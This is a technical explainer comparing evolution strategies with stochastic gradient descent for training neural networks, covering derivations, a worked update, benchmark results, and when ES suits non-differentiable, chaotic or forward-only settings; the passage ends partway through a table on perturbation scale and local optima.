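# Evolution strategies versus stochastic gradient descent for training neural network weights

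## How SGD and evolution strategies each train a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of them, and a language model has billions. Training searches for weight values that make the network good at a task. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Evolution strategies (ES) test random changes to the weights instead of using calculus on the network. An ES run makes copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, measures how well each copy does the task, and moves the original weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

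SGD trains almost every large network in use today. ES dates to the 1960s, but Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) recall in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that researchers long expected evolutionary methods to work poorly above about 10,000 weights. That expectation weakened after Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used ES to train networks that play Atari games and make simulated robots walk, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It weakened further when Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every weight of language models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per update, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.

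### The gradient step

Let θ be the list of the network's d weights. Given an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, the network produces an output, here a probability for each of the ten digits. A loss function L(θ) measures the mismatch between that output and the right answer as a single number, where lower is better. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Subtracting a small enough multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss.

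Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the network's d weights. A network is a chain of simple operations, mostly matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions between them. The forward pass runs the chain from the input to the loss and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass runs from the loss towards the input and applies the chain rule at each operation, multiplying the derivative passed back from the later operations by that operation's own derivative. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights and takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. Every operation between the weights and the loss must have a usable derivative, and the intermediate results take up memory until the backward pass reaches them.

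Computing the loss over the whole training set for each step would be slow. SGD takes a small random sample instead, a mini-batch B, and makes the step

θ ← θ − α ∇L_B(θ),

where α is the learning rate. The "stochastic" in the name refers to this sampling, and it means that SGD also follows an estimate. Zhang and colleagues measured how rough the estimate is on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network of 3,274,634 weights: the gradients from two random mini-batches at the same point had an average correlation of only 39%.

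### The evolution strategies loop

ES maximizes a score F(θ) instead of minimizing a loss. F can be the negative of the loss, in which case both methods optimize the same objective, or any number computed by running the network, such as the points it wins in a game or the share of puzzles it solves. The user chooses the perturbation scale σ, the population size N and the learning rate α.

1. Draw N noise vectors ε_1, …, ε_N. Each holds d independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
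2. For each i, build the copy with weights θ + σε_i, run it on the task and record its score F_i.
3. Normalise the scores: Z_i = (F_i − mean) / (standard deviation), both taken over the N scores of this round.
4. Average the noise vectors with the normalised scores as coefficients: (1/N) Σ Z_i ε_i.
5. Step: θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Z_i ε_i. Throw the copies away and return to line 1.

The update moves θ towards the noise of copies that scored above average (positive Z_i) and away from the noise of copies that scored below average (negative Z_i), so a bad copy is as informative as a good one.

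In practice, the program stores only a random seed for each noise vector in line 1 and regenerates the vector when needed, because each vector is as long as the full list of weights and would take a lot of memory for a large model. Qiu and colleagues add the noise to the model one layer at a time, score the model, and then subtract the same noise, so they need extra memory for only one layer. Salimans and colleagues spread the copies over more than a thousand processors. Each processor had the seeds for all the copies, so the processors had to exchange only one number per copy.

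Line 3 converts the scores to z-scores so that the size of the step doesn't depend on the score's units. Without it, a game that awards thousands of points would move the weights a thousand times as far as a game that awards single points. Salimans and colleagues rank the copies instead, so one extreme score cannot dominate the average, but the update then ignores the size of the differences between scores. Zhang and colleagues used raw scores on MNIST, where scoring adds no random noise. For language models, Qiu and colleagues remove one source of such noise by making each copy always choose its most probable next token, so two copies differ in score only because their weights differ.

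Published versions of line 5 put σ in different places, so a learning rate taken from one version can be badly wrong in another. Salimans and colleagues multiply the average by 1/σ. Zhang and colleagues include σ in the noise, v_i = σε_i, and so divide by σ². Qiu and colleagues include the factor in α, as in the loop above. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) uses this last form to tune a seven-billion-weight language model with σ = 0.001 and α = 5 × 10⁻⁴. With the 1/σ formula, the same step would require α = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

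### What the loop climbs

The loop looks like a rule of thumb, but it has an exact reading as gradient ascent on a blurred version of F. Define the smoothed objective as the average score of all the noisy copies around a point:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

where E is the average over the Gaussian noise ε. To find its gradient, write x = θ + σε for the weights of a copy. These are Gaussian around θ, with density

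p(x; θ) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − θ‖² / 2σ²),

and the smoothed objective becomes an integral over all possible copies:

F_σ(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x; θ) dx.

In this form θ appears only in the density. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor, ∇p = p · (x − θ)/σ², and so

∇F_σ(θ) = ∫ F(x) ((x − θ)/σ²) p(x; θ) dx.

Since x − θ = σε, this is

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

Averaging over N draws instead of over all noise, and using normalised scores instead of raw ones, gives line 5 with the 1/σ written out. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) derives the general form, which works for any noise distribution with a differentiable log-density.

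The derivation never differentiates F. The change of variable moves θ out of F and into the bell curve, which is smooth and has a known formula, so F enters only as a number that multiplies the noise. The network can therefore contain a rounding operation, a sorting step or a call to an outside program, which backpropagation cannot handle without a workaround. ES is called a zeroth-order method because it uses only values of the objective, not its derivatives. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, note that F_σ has a gradient even where F is discontinuous.

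For example, let F(θ) be the score of a network with a single weight θ, equal to 1 if θ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The derivative of F is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent cannot improve θ. The smoothed objective that ES uses is the probability that a noisy copy of θ lands above zero, which rises in a smooth S-curve. At θ = −σ, about 16% of copies land above zero and the slope is 0.24/σ. At θ = −5σ, the slope is still positive, but only about three copies in ten million land above zero, too few for a practical population to find. A real network's accuracy also changes in jumps, when an answer flips between right and wrong. SGD users therefore train on a smooth substitute for accuracy, while ES can train on accuracy directly if σ is large enough for the copies to give different answers.

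Blurring can also smooth out narrow traps in the score, which is one reason to use a larger σ. As σ shrinks, F_σ approaches F, and ES approaches SGD with extra noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this at σ = 0.002. They added just enough random noise to the true MNIST gradients to match how well the ES estimate correlated with them, then trained on the result. With the same sequence of mini-batches, the learning curve almost coincided with that of ES using 10,000 copies, including the small fluctuations.

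The estimator has a weakness that most implementations repair in some way. Noise averages to zero, so in theory adding a constant to F changes nothing, but in any finite sample the noise vectors do not quite cancel and the constant leaks into the update. Suppose the unperturbed score is −2, σ is 0.1, and the drawn noise happens to average 0.3 in one weight. The leak is then (−2/0.1) × 0.3 = −6 in that weight, which can easily be larger than the gradient. Subtracting the mean score, as the z-score does, removes nearly all of it. Salimans and colleagues also use antithetic pairs, two copies with the same noise and opposite signs, ε and −ε. Because both signs are equally likely, the gradient is also

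∇F_σ(θ) = (1/2σ) E[(F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)) ε].

The difference exactly cancels the constant and any curvature that lowers both copies' scores by the same amount. However, N copies now explore only N/2 directions. Qiu and colleagues omit the pairs, ranks, weight decay and the Adam optimiser to keep their algorithm simple.

### One update by hand

For example, a model with two weights could predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The current weights are (1, 1), and the training example has input (1, 2) and target 5. The model predicts 3, so the loss, which is half the squared error, is ½(3 − 5)² = 2.

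For SGD, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is 3 − 5 = −2, and the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights are the inputs, 1 and 2. Multiplying these, by the chain rule, gives the gradient (−2, −4). With α = 0.1, the weights move by (0.2, 0.4) to (1.2, 1.4). The new prediction is 4.0 and the loss is 0.5.

For ES, the score is the negative loss, σ is 0.1, and there are four copies in two antithetic pairs. The noise values are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

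| Noise ε | Weights of the copy | Prediction | Score F | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 3.3 | −1.445 | 1.15 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 | −2.645 | −1.20 |
| (−1, 1.5) | (0.9, 1.15) | 3.2 | −1.620 | 0.81 |
| (1, −1.5) | (1.1, 0.85) | 2.8 | −2.420 | −0.76 |

Multiplying each noise vector by its z-score and averaging gives (0.20, 1.18). With α = 0.375, which makes the step the same length as the SGD step, the weights move to (1.07, 1.44). The prediction is now 3.96 and the loss about 0.55.

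So ES got nearly as far as SGD, in a direction about 17 degrees away from SGD's. With raw scores and the 1/σ formula, the ES estimate of the gradient is (1, 6), whereas the true gradient of the score is (2, 4). The whole error comes from having only four copies, and the usual remedy is a larger N. Smoothing adds no error here because the score is a quadratic function, which Gaussian blurring shifts by a constant without changing its slope, so an average over endless draws would be exactly (2, 4). SGD used one forward and one backward pass, while ES used four forward passes. This gap in computation widens in large models because a backward pass gives a derivative for every weight, while each copy gives a single number.

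### Where the method came from, and its relatives

The first evolution strategy was a procedure for wind-tunnel experiments. According to *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002), students at the Technical University of Berlin, among them Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, used it in June 1964 to adjust a jointed plate in an air flow. They changed all the variables at once, slightly and at random, and kept the new setting unless it was worse. In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that steps of fixed size could leave the search stuck short of the optimum, which led to the use of Gaussian noise. Versions from the 1970s produced many offspring per round and kept only the best. Wierstra and colleagues replaced the surviving individuals with a probability distribution over solutions, and moved both its centre and its spread by gradient ascent. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit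 from adapting the spread σ, so they simplified the method for neural networks by holding σ fixed and moving only the centre, as in the loop above.

Evolution strategies (ES) now bear little resemblance to biological evolution. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a plain-language companion to the Salimans paper, recommends thinking of ES simply as a black-box optimisation method. A genetic algorithm is closer to the biology. It keeps a population of separate networks and lets the best ones reproduce with random mutations, but never combines their scores into a direction for updating the weights. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used this method to evolve networks with more than four million weights for Atari games and simulated walking. They class ES, by contrast, as a gradient-based method because it performs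 SGD on an estimated gradient.

Experiments show the difference between selecting copies and averaging them. When Dailey and colleagues tuned a language model on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per update, after some point in training practically every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. A method that waits for a better copy would have stopped there. They also tried stepping along the noise of the single best copy, scaled down to the length of a normal update. This also improved the model, but less than the weighted average did. Salimans and colleagues had written that noise must occasionally produce a copy with a better return. The Sudoku runs suggest that the copies only need to differ from one another in a way that tracks the slope.

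CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts the shape of the noise. The loop above adds noise of the same size in every direction, whereas CMA-ES estimates from round to round which weights should vary together and shapes the noise to match. This requires a matrix with about d²/2 distinct entries, more than five trillion for the MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues, so its uses on language models have stayed small. Qiu and colleagues list a final layer of 325 weights and adapters of up to 1,600. Other methods evolve the wiring of the network, which ES leaves fixed. The best known is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which, as *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) summarises it, evolves the connections together with the weights and protects new structures by grouping similar networks into species.

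The closest relative comes from engineering. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes, shifts all the weights at once by a random vector cΔ, measures the loss on both sides, and estimates the derivative for weight i as

(L(θ + cΔ) − L(θ − cΔ)) / (2cΔ_i).

SPSA estimates the gradient from two measurements regardless of the number of weights, d, whereas changing one weight at a time takes 2d. Its formula divides by Δ_i, the random perturbation for weight i. If every Δ_i is +1 or −1, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it, and the formula becomes the ES estimator for one antithetic pair with coin-flip noise. With Gaussian noise the two methods differ, because ES still multiplies, while dividing by a value near zero makes the estimate very large. In practice,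 they differ more in population size than in formula. MeZO, an SPSA-style optimiser for language models, uses one pair per step. According to Qiu and colleagues, it cut memory use sharply but tuned models no better than competing methods.

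## Deciding whether a problem suits evolution strategies

SGD is the better choice for most networks, because one backward pass gives a gradient that ES can only estimate from many forward passes. ES is worth considering when the score has no usable gradient, when the gradient is too erratic to follow, or when the hardware cannot run a backward pass. On an ordinary problem, the gap between the two methods depends mainly on the number of weights and the number of perturbed copies ES evaluates.

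### What a step costs and how well it points

An SGD step takes about as long as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass (Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Backpropagation*). The paper also cites a theoretical limit of four forward passes for the whole step, however many weights the network has. An ES step that evaluates N copies of the network takes N forward passes on the same data, so with 10,000 copies it takes over 3,000 times as much computation as an SGD step.

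For this price ES gets only a rough direction. Cosine similarity measures how rough: it is 1 when the estimate points exactly along the true gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Suppose that σ is small enough for the score to change in a straight line across the perturbations, that the scores contain no random noise, and that a baseline has removed the constant. Copy i then scores σ(g·ε_i) more than the unperturbed weights, where g is the true gradient, and the ES estimate is

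ĝ = (1/N) Σ (g·ε_i) ε_i.

In the direction of g, the estimate has the right length on average, ‖g‖. The other d − 1 directions should receive nothing, but in each of them a single copy adds a random error with mean zero and variance ‖g‖². Averaging over N copies cuts this variance to ‖g‖²/N. All the errors together have a squared length of about ‖g‖²d/N, so

cosine ≈ ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + ‖g‖²d/N) = √(N/(N + d)).

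*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives the same variance for one random direction, (d − 1)‖g‖², and notes that it remains even when the slope along that direction is exact. The cosine formula is slightly too high for very small N. Flügel and colleagues prove that the average cosine for a single direction is √(2/(πd)), about 20% lower than the formula gives.

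Antithetic pairs explore only N/2 directions, so N/2 replaces N in the formula. The table gives both versions, with the correlations that Zhang and colleagues measured on their MNIST network. (For gradients this long, correlation and cosine are practically the same number.)

| Weights d | Copies N | Cosine, independent noise | Cosine, antithetic pairs | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,274,634 | 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
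| 3,274,634 | 274,000 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 million | 50,000 | 0.13 | 0.09 | – |
| 4 billion | 30 | 0.00009 | 0.00006 | – |

Zhang and colleagues do not mention antithetic pairs, but both of their measurements match the formula for pairs, so their code probably used them.

A low cosine between the ES estimate and the true gradient slows training but doesn't stop it. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step along a direction with cosine c lowers the loss by c² times as much as the best step along the true gradient. When the number of forward passes N is much smaller than the number of weights d, c² is about N/d. ES then needs about d forward passes to match one exact gradient step, whether it uses them in one large population or many small ones. For 3 million weights, ES needs about 3 million forward passes, while an exact gradient step takes about as much compute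 as three.

The penalty is usually smaller for real networks, because their loss has sharp curvature in some directions and almost none in most others, and errors along flat directions do little harm. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives two copies of every input. This doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder for ES, provided that the noise and the learning rate shrink to match. Qiu and colleagues could tune billions of weights with 30 copies of the model for a related reason, explained in the section on population and step length.

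### Measurements on image classification

The standard comparisons on supervised problems, from 2017 and 2019, are old but show how the formula relates to accuracy. With 10,000 copies per update and mini-batches of 50 images, ES trained the large MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues to 96.99% test accuracy in 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for SGD. A correlation of 3.9% was therefore enough to come within two percentage points of SGD. ES used 20 million forward passes, while SGD used the equivalent of about 6,000.

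To estimate what ES needs to match SGD, Zhang and colleagues trained with true gradients plus added noise, the previous section's stand-in for ES. After 40,000 updates, accuracy was 98.39% when the noisy gradients had a 4% correlation with the true ones, 98.99% at 20%, and 99.11% without added noise. ES needs about 274,000 copies of the network per update to reach the 20% correlation. Actual ES reached 99% only on a much smaller network of 28,938 weights, using 50,000 copies. With 10,000 copies, the small network stayed near 98.7% even after 20,000 updates.

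In *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their variant of ES also adapts a separate noise scale for each weight. The table gives test accuracy after 20,000 updates.

| Weights | SGD | ES, N = 10,000 | N = 50,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
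| 358,629 | 88.7% | 80.03% | 86.32% | 88.17% | 89.48% |
| 895,973 | 88.79% | 81.48% | 87.08% | 88.47% | 89.08% |

ES matched SGD at 200,000 copies, but SGD had not finished improving. After 80,000 updates, SGD reached 91.7% on the smaller network and 92.01% on the larger one. Lenc and colleagues report that each ES update with 20,000 copies took 20 seconds on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). At that rate, 20,000 updates with 200,000 copies would take the same GPUs about 46 days. They call ES for ordinary differentiable weights possible but computationally impractical.

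Settings that work on MNIST may not carry over to CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from 96.99% to 97.44% by scoring each perturbed copy of the network on its own random images. On CIFAR-10, Lenc and colleagues got consistently better results when the copies shared a batch, probably because differences between batches obscured the differences between copies. In their runs, ES also needed batch normalisation, which rescales a network's intermediate values, to be competitive.

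More updates can replace a large population, which is consistent with the estimate of d forward passes. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, reports experiments from a 2023 thesis that used one perturbed copy and one unperturbed run per update. The network had about 80,000 weights. After ten passes through the training data, perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. After 450,000 updates with batches of 4,000 to 10,000 images, perturbation reached about 97%, close to backpropagation's early peak of 97.5–98%. With batches of 4,000, those updates amount to 30,000 passes through the data. Perturbation did worse on a deeper network with five hidden layers, reaching 73.1% after ten passes.

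Some architectures also lose much more accuracy than others when the update direction is poor. Flügel and colleagues trained networks using the exact slope along 16 random directions per step, a cleaner signal than the score differences ES uses. They chose these directions in the space of the network's intermediate values, which are fewer than its weights. On MNIST, a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, had a test error of 1.86%, compared with 0.68% using the true gradient. A small vision transformer had a test error of 36.06%, compared with 2.36%. A transformer trained from random weights with few directions per step is likely to show the larger gap.

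### What memory and parallel machines change

The memory that backpropagation uses for intermediate results matters most in recurrent networks and simulations, which apply the same function over many time steps. For a sequence of T steps, plain backpropagation needs T times the memory of a single step. Checkpointing stores only some of the states and recomputes the rest, which reduces the factor to about √T but takes more computation. ES keeps only the current state of each perturbed copy, so its memory use does not grow with T.

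Parallel machines shorten training time but do not reduce the total computation. If each copy of the network has its own processor, an ES update takes the time of one forward pass plus the time to combine the results, while an SGD step on one processor takes the time of three forward passes. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, so the speed-up was roughly in proportion to the number of cores. SGD can also split a batch across processors, but the processors then have to exchange whole gradients, which contain one number per weight.

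Combining the noise vectors can become the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues needed about 90 seconds on one processor to average the noise vectors from 10,000 copies of their large MNIST network. When each copy perturbed only 5,000 of the weights, they needed 50,000 copies to reach the same final accuracy, but combining them took 1.4 seconds.

Ordinary ES also uses GPUs inefficiently, because GPUs are fast only when many computations share the same large matrix, and each ES copy has its own matrices. Sarkar and colleagues build the noise for an m × n weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, of sizes m × r and r × n, with r as small as 1. All the copies can then share the multiplication by the unperturbed weights, and each adds only a small correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 1, the noise shrinks from about 17 million numbers to 8,192. The method ran at up to 91% of the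 speed of ordinary batch inference, and the largest population exceeded one million. Populations like those of Lenc and colleagues are therefore far more practical than they were in 2019. The cosine formula still applies, however, so a network with a good gradient still trains with much less computation under SGD.

### Rewards that arrive at the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called a policy, to choose actions in an environment such as a game or a robot simulator. The feedback is a reward, which may arrive only at the end of an episode (one complete run). The environment's derivatives are usually unavailable, so backpropagation cannot trace the reward back to the weights.

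Policy-gradient methods need backpropagation only through the policy, because the policy chooses its actions at random. Backpropagation gives the effect of each weight on the probability of the chosen actions, and the update makes the actions from successful episodes more likely. When a single reward covers T actions, the method cannot separate their contributions. Each action adds its own noise to the gradient estimate, so the variance grows nearly in proportion to T. ES adds noise to the weights once per episode, so this part of its variance does not depend on T.

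Salimans and colleagues derive this comparison by assuming that both methods explore a similar amount and that no single action has much influence on the total reward. Policy-gradient methods can reduce their variance by giving later rewards less weight, or by training a second network to predict future reward. Both can bias the gradient if actions have long-lasting effects. The case for ES is therefore strongest when episodes are long, actions have delayed consequences, and there is no good way to predict the final reward.

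"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (2017) compared ES with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method, on six control problems in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On all six, ES matched the performance that TRPO reached after 5 million simulation steps, but the number of steps it needed varied a lot by task. ES needed 0.30 times as many steps as TRPO on a swimming task and 0.58 times as many on a running task, but 6.94 times as many on a hopping task and 7.88 times as many on a walking task.

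Salimans and colleagues compared ES on 51 Atari games with A3C, a policy-gradient method that also trains a reward predictor. ES used 1 billion game frames and A3C used 320 million, but the amount of network computation was about the same because ES needed neither a backward pass nor a predictor. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. The ES runs took about an hour on 720 processors, and the A3C runs took a day. Salimans and colleagues also varied how often the policy acts in Pong, which changes the number of actions in an episode. The learning curves stayed about the same, as expected from the variance argument.

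ES can fail on a problem with delayed rewards if every copy of the network gets the same score, because the weighted average then contains no information about how to improve the weights, however long the run. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must get many moves right before the first reward.

These comparisons used TRPO and A3C, and newer policy-gradient methods are stronger. Sarkar and colleagues found that their low-rank noise performs as well as ordinary ES on reinforcement learning tasks and runs faster, but that result compares two forms of ES. The most active successor to this work is fine-tuning language models on a score for the final answer, where the main alternative to ES is GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. A later section compares the two.

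### Gradients that explode

A gradient can be useless even when every operation has a derivative. Suppose each state of a simulation depends on the previous one, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, θ). By the chain rule, the effect of the weights θ at an early step on a late state contains a product of Jacobians, one for each step in between. Each Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. If these matrices typically stretch some direction by more than a factor of one, the product grows exponentially. A factor of 1.1 per step becomes about 4 × 10¹⁶ after 400 steps. Chaotic systems behave this way, since a tiny early change leads to a very different outcome.

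Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, tried to train Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk by backpropagating the reward through 400 steps of a differentiable physics engine. No setting in an extensive search produced a useful policy, and neither did clipping large gradients. Truncated backpropagation, which cuts the chain of derivatives every few steps, worked only for a narrow range of segment lengths. With shorter segments, the robot lunged a short way and stopped, and with longer ones, training failed.

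Averaging more gradient samples does not solve the problem, because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, while the gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ES avoids the product of matrices because it uses only the final scores. If every score lies between −1 and 1, one copy adds at most ‖ε‖/σ to the gradient estimate, however chaotic the simulation is. The smoothed objective also averages over the jagged detail that makes the exact gradient misleading.

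Metz and colleagues recommend such methods for chaotic systems, but they point out that the computation required grows with the number of weights. As alternatives, they describe switching a recurrent network to an architecture with better-behaved Jacobians, such as an LSTM, or starting from different weights. An engineer who needs accurate physics has less freedom to change the system. Even on Ant, PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, easily outperformed all of their attempts to train with backpropagated gradients. The failure of backpropagation through a simulator therefore does not prove that ES is the best remaining choice.

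ES has a cost problem of its own on long computations, since each copy must run to the end before the weights can change. Scoring short pieces instead gives faster updates but introduces a bias, because the score of a late piece also depends on the weights that shaped the earlier ones. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, remove the bias with a small change to the loop:

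1. Give each copy its own saved state and a running total ξ_i of its noise, starting at zero.
2. Draw fresh noise ε_i with standard deviation σ, and run each copy for K steps from its saved state with weights θ + ε_i.
3. Add ε_i to ξ_i.
4. Estimate the gradient as (1/(Nσ²)) Σ ξ_i L_i, where L_i is the copy's loss over those K steps. Update θ and return to line 2.

Ordinary ES on short pieces would multiply the loss by only the current piece's noise, ε_i. Multiplying by the running total also accounts for the noise in earlier pieces, which still affects the current loss through the saved state.

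Vicol and colleagues used persistent ES to choose a learning-rate schedule for training an MNIST network over 5,000 steps. When they split the training run into pieces of 10 or 100 steps, persistent ES found a good schedule and ordinary ES settled on a poor one. With 10-step pieces, each update needs 500 times less computation than a full run. Persistent ES also worked when the objective was accuracy on held-out images, which has no useful gradient. The schedule has two adjustable numbers and the largest hyperparameter test has 29, far fewer than the weights in a typical neural network, so the penalty for large d hardly arises.

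The variance of the running totals can grow as the number of pieces increases. Later methods address this by reusing the same noise from piece to piece. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023) presents one such method, and *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) introduces another, ES-Single. ES-Single outperformed persistent ES (2021) on every task in the second paper, so it is a better starting point today.

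### Networks of realistic neurons

Models of biological neurons combine several of these difficulties. A model neuron's voltage rises and falls abruptly when it fires, and each spike produces a very large derivative. Simulating one second of activity also takes thousands of tiny time steps.

Hazelden, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary algorithms as an alternative to backpropagation for supervised training*, trained recurrent networks of 128 such neurons to decide which of three signals appeared most often in a stream. ES used 100 copies per update. The outcome depended on the neurons and on the length of the simulation:

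- With gentle spikes and 300 milliseconds of activity, both methods passed 95% accuracy at a similar speed.
- With sharper and more frequent spikes, backpropagation still learned the task, but more slowly than ES.
- With gentle spikes and a full second of activity, or 10,000 time steps, backpropagation needed more than 25 gigabytes of memory and could not finish. ES trained the network.

The memory result is the weakest of the three arguments for ES, because many GPUs now have more than 25 gigabytes of memory and checkpointing could reduce the requirement. The instability is a more fundamental problem. In a separate test with a single neuron and ten seconds of activity, backpropagation produced gradients that could have the wrong sign, while ES followed the general trend of the loss. For simpler spiking models, researchers often replace the derivative of the spike with a smooth substitute,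 called a surrogate gradient. Anyone working with those models should try surrogate gradients before ES.

### Hard choices, discrete weights and forward-only hardware

A network may contain a hard choice, such as attending to exactly one part of an image or sending an input to exactly one of several subnetworks. Like the one-weight threshold in the previous section, a hard choice gives SGD no slope to follow, so people usually train a soft version instead. ES can train the hard version directly if the noise flips some choices. ES beat SGD in a routing experiment of this kind, described in the section on starting from trained weights.

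When only part of a network is non-differentiable, ES can train that part and SGD can train the rest. Lenc and colleagues used ES to decide which weights of a text-to-speech network to keep and SGD to set their values. ES needed far fewer copies for the keep-or-drop decisions than for training all the weights. The results were comparable to those of a standard method that trains with SGD and gradually removes weights.

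ES can optimize any score, but a smooth loss is often the better choice if it tracks the real goal well. Lenc and colleagues tried accuracy instead of the smooth loss as the ES objective on image classification, and it did worse. Accuracy on a small batch can take only a few values, so many perturbed copies of the network tie or differ by a single image.

Weights restricted to whole numbers pose a similar problem, because a gradient step is usually too small to reach the next allowed value. Sarkar and colleagues trained an integer-only recurrent language model with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a Transformer with ordinary 32-bit weights trained by backpropagation. Because the models also differ in architecture, the comparison shows that ES can train an integer-only model but not that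 ES is the better optimiser. The section on pretraining covers this experiment in more detail.

Some hardware cannot run a backward pass. Chips built to run trained models may lack the memory for it, and some experimental devices compute with physical processes that cannot be reversed. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) simulates training by perturbation for such devices. On a network with about 25,500 weights, this method reached a final accuracy of 91.6%, the same as backpropagation.

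In the simulations, the time needed to estimate the gradient accurately also rises in proportion to the number of weights when noise is added to the weights, in line with the formula above. It rises only with the square root of that number when noise is added to the inputs of the neurons, because a network has far fewer neurons than weights. Unlike ES, this second method, called node perturbation, requires access to the inside of the network.

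### Questions to ask before choosing

1. **Does the score, or a smooth substitute for it, have a gradient?** If so, start with SGD. Consider ES if the substitute keeps improving while the real score does not.
2. **Is the gradient stable?** Compute it with several random seeds and for several sequence lengths. If the spread grows exponentially with length, try truncation, a different architecture or, for reinforcement learning, PPO. ES is a good candidate if these fail or would change the system that the user wants to study.
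3. **How much of the network lacks a gradient?** If the answer is a small part, use ES for that part and SGD for the rest. The cost of ES then depends on the size of the small part.
4. **How many forward passes can the budget cover?** For training from random weights, the image experiments suggest at least 10,000 copies per update over thousands of updates, even for networks with under a million weights. With a much smaller budget, shrink the network or start from weights that SGD has already trained.
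5. **What does one evaluation cost?** ES may need three to ten times as many environment steps as a policy-gradient method. That is acceptable for a fast simulator on many idle processors, but not for a physical robot or for answers that people must grade by hand.
6. **Do the copies get different scores?** Score a few dozen copies once each, and score the unperturbed weights several times. If the scores of the copies vary no more than the repeated scores of the same weights, ES has almost nothing to learn from at that σ. Try a larger σ before giving up on the method.

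## How the perturbation scale decides whether ES can leave a poor region

Training can reach a local optimum, where every small change to the weights lowers the score even though much better weights exist further away. Any method that follows the local slope of the score F can get stuck there. ES instead climbs the smoothed objective F_σ, so a local optimum of F stops an ES run only if it is still a peak after smoothing, which depends mostly on the perturbation scale σ.

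### A ripple that smoothing removes

Take a single weight θ and a score to maximise:

F(θ) = −θ²/2 + 0.2 cos(2πθ).

The first term is a broad hill that peaks at θ = 0, and the second adds a ripple with crests 1 apart. The best score is 0.2, at θ = 0. The ripple also makes a lower peak on each side, at θ = ±0.88, where the score is −0.24. The score dips to −0.34 between 0.88 and 0, so gradient ascent that reaches 0.88 stays there.

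Averaging over Gaussian noise lowers the broad hill by σ²/2 without changing its shape. The average of cos(2π(θ + σε)) is exp(−2π²σ²) cos(2πθ), so the ripple keeps its spacing and shrinks:

F_σ(θ) = −θ²/2 − σ²/2 + 0.2 exp(−2π²σ²) cos(2πθ).

The table follows a run that starts in the trap at 0.88, with enough copies per update to average out the sampling error.

| σ | Ripple left | Side peaks | Where the run ends |
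|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 100% | ±0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 82% | ±0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 45% | none | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4% | none | 0 |

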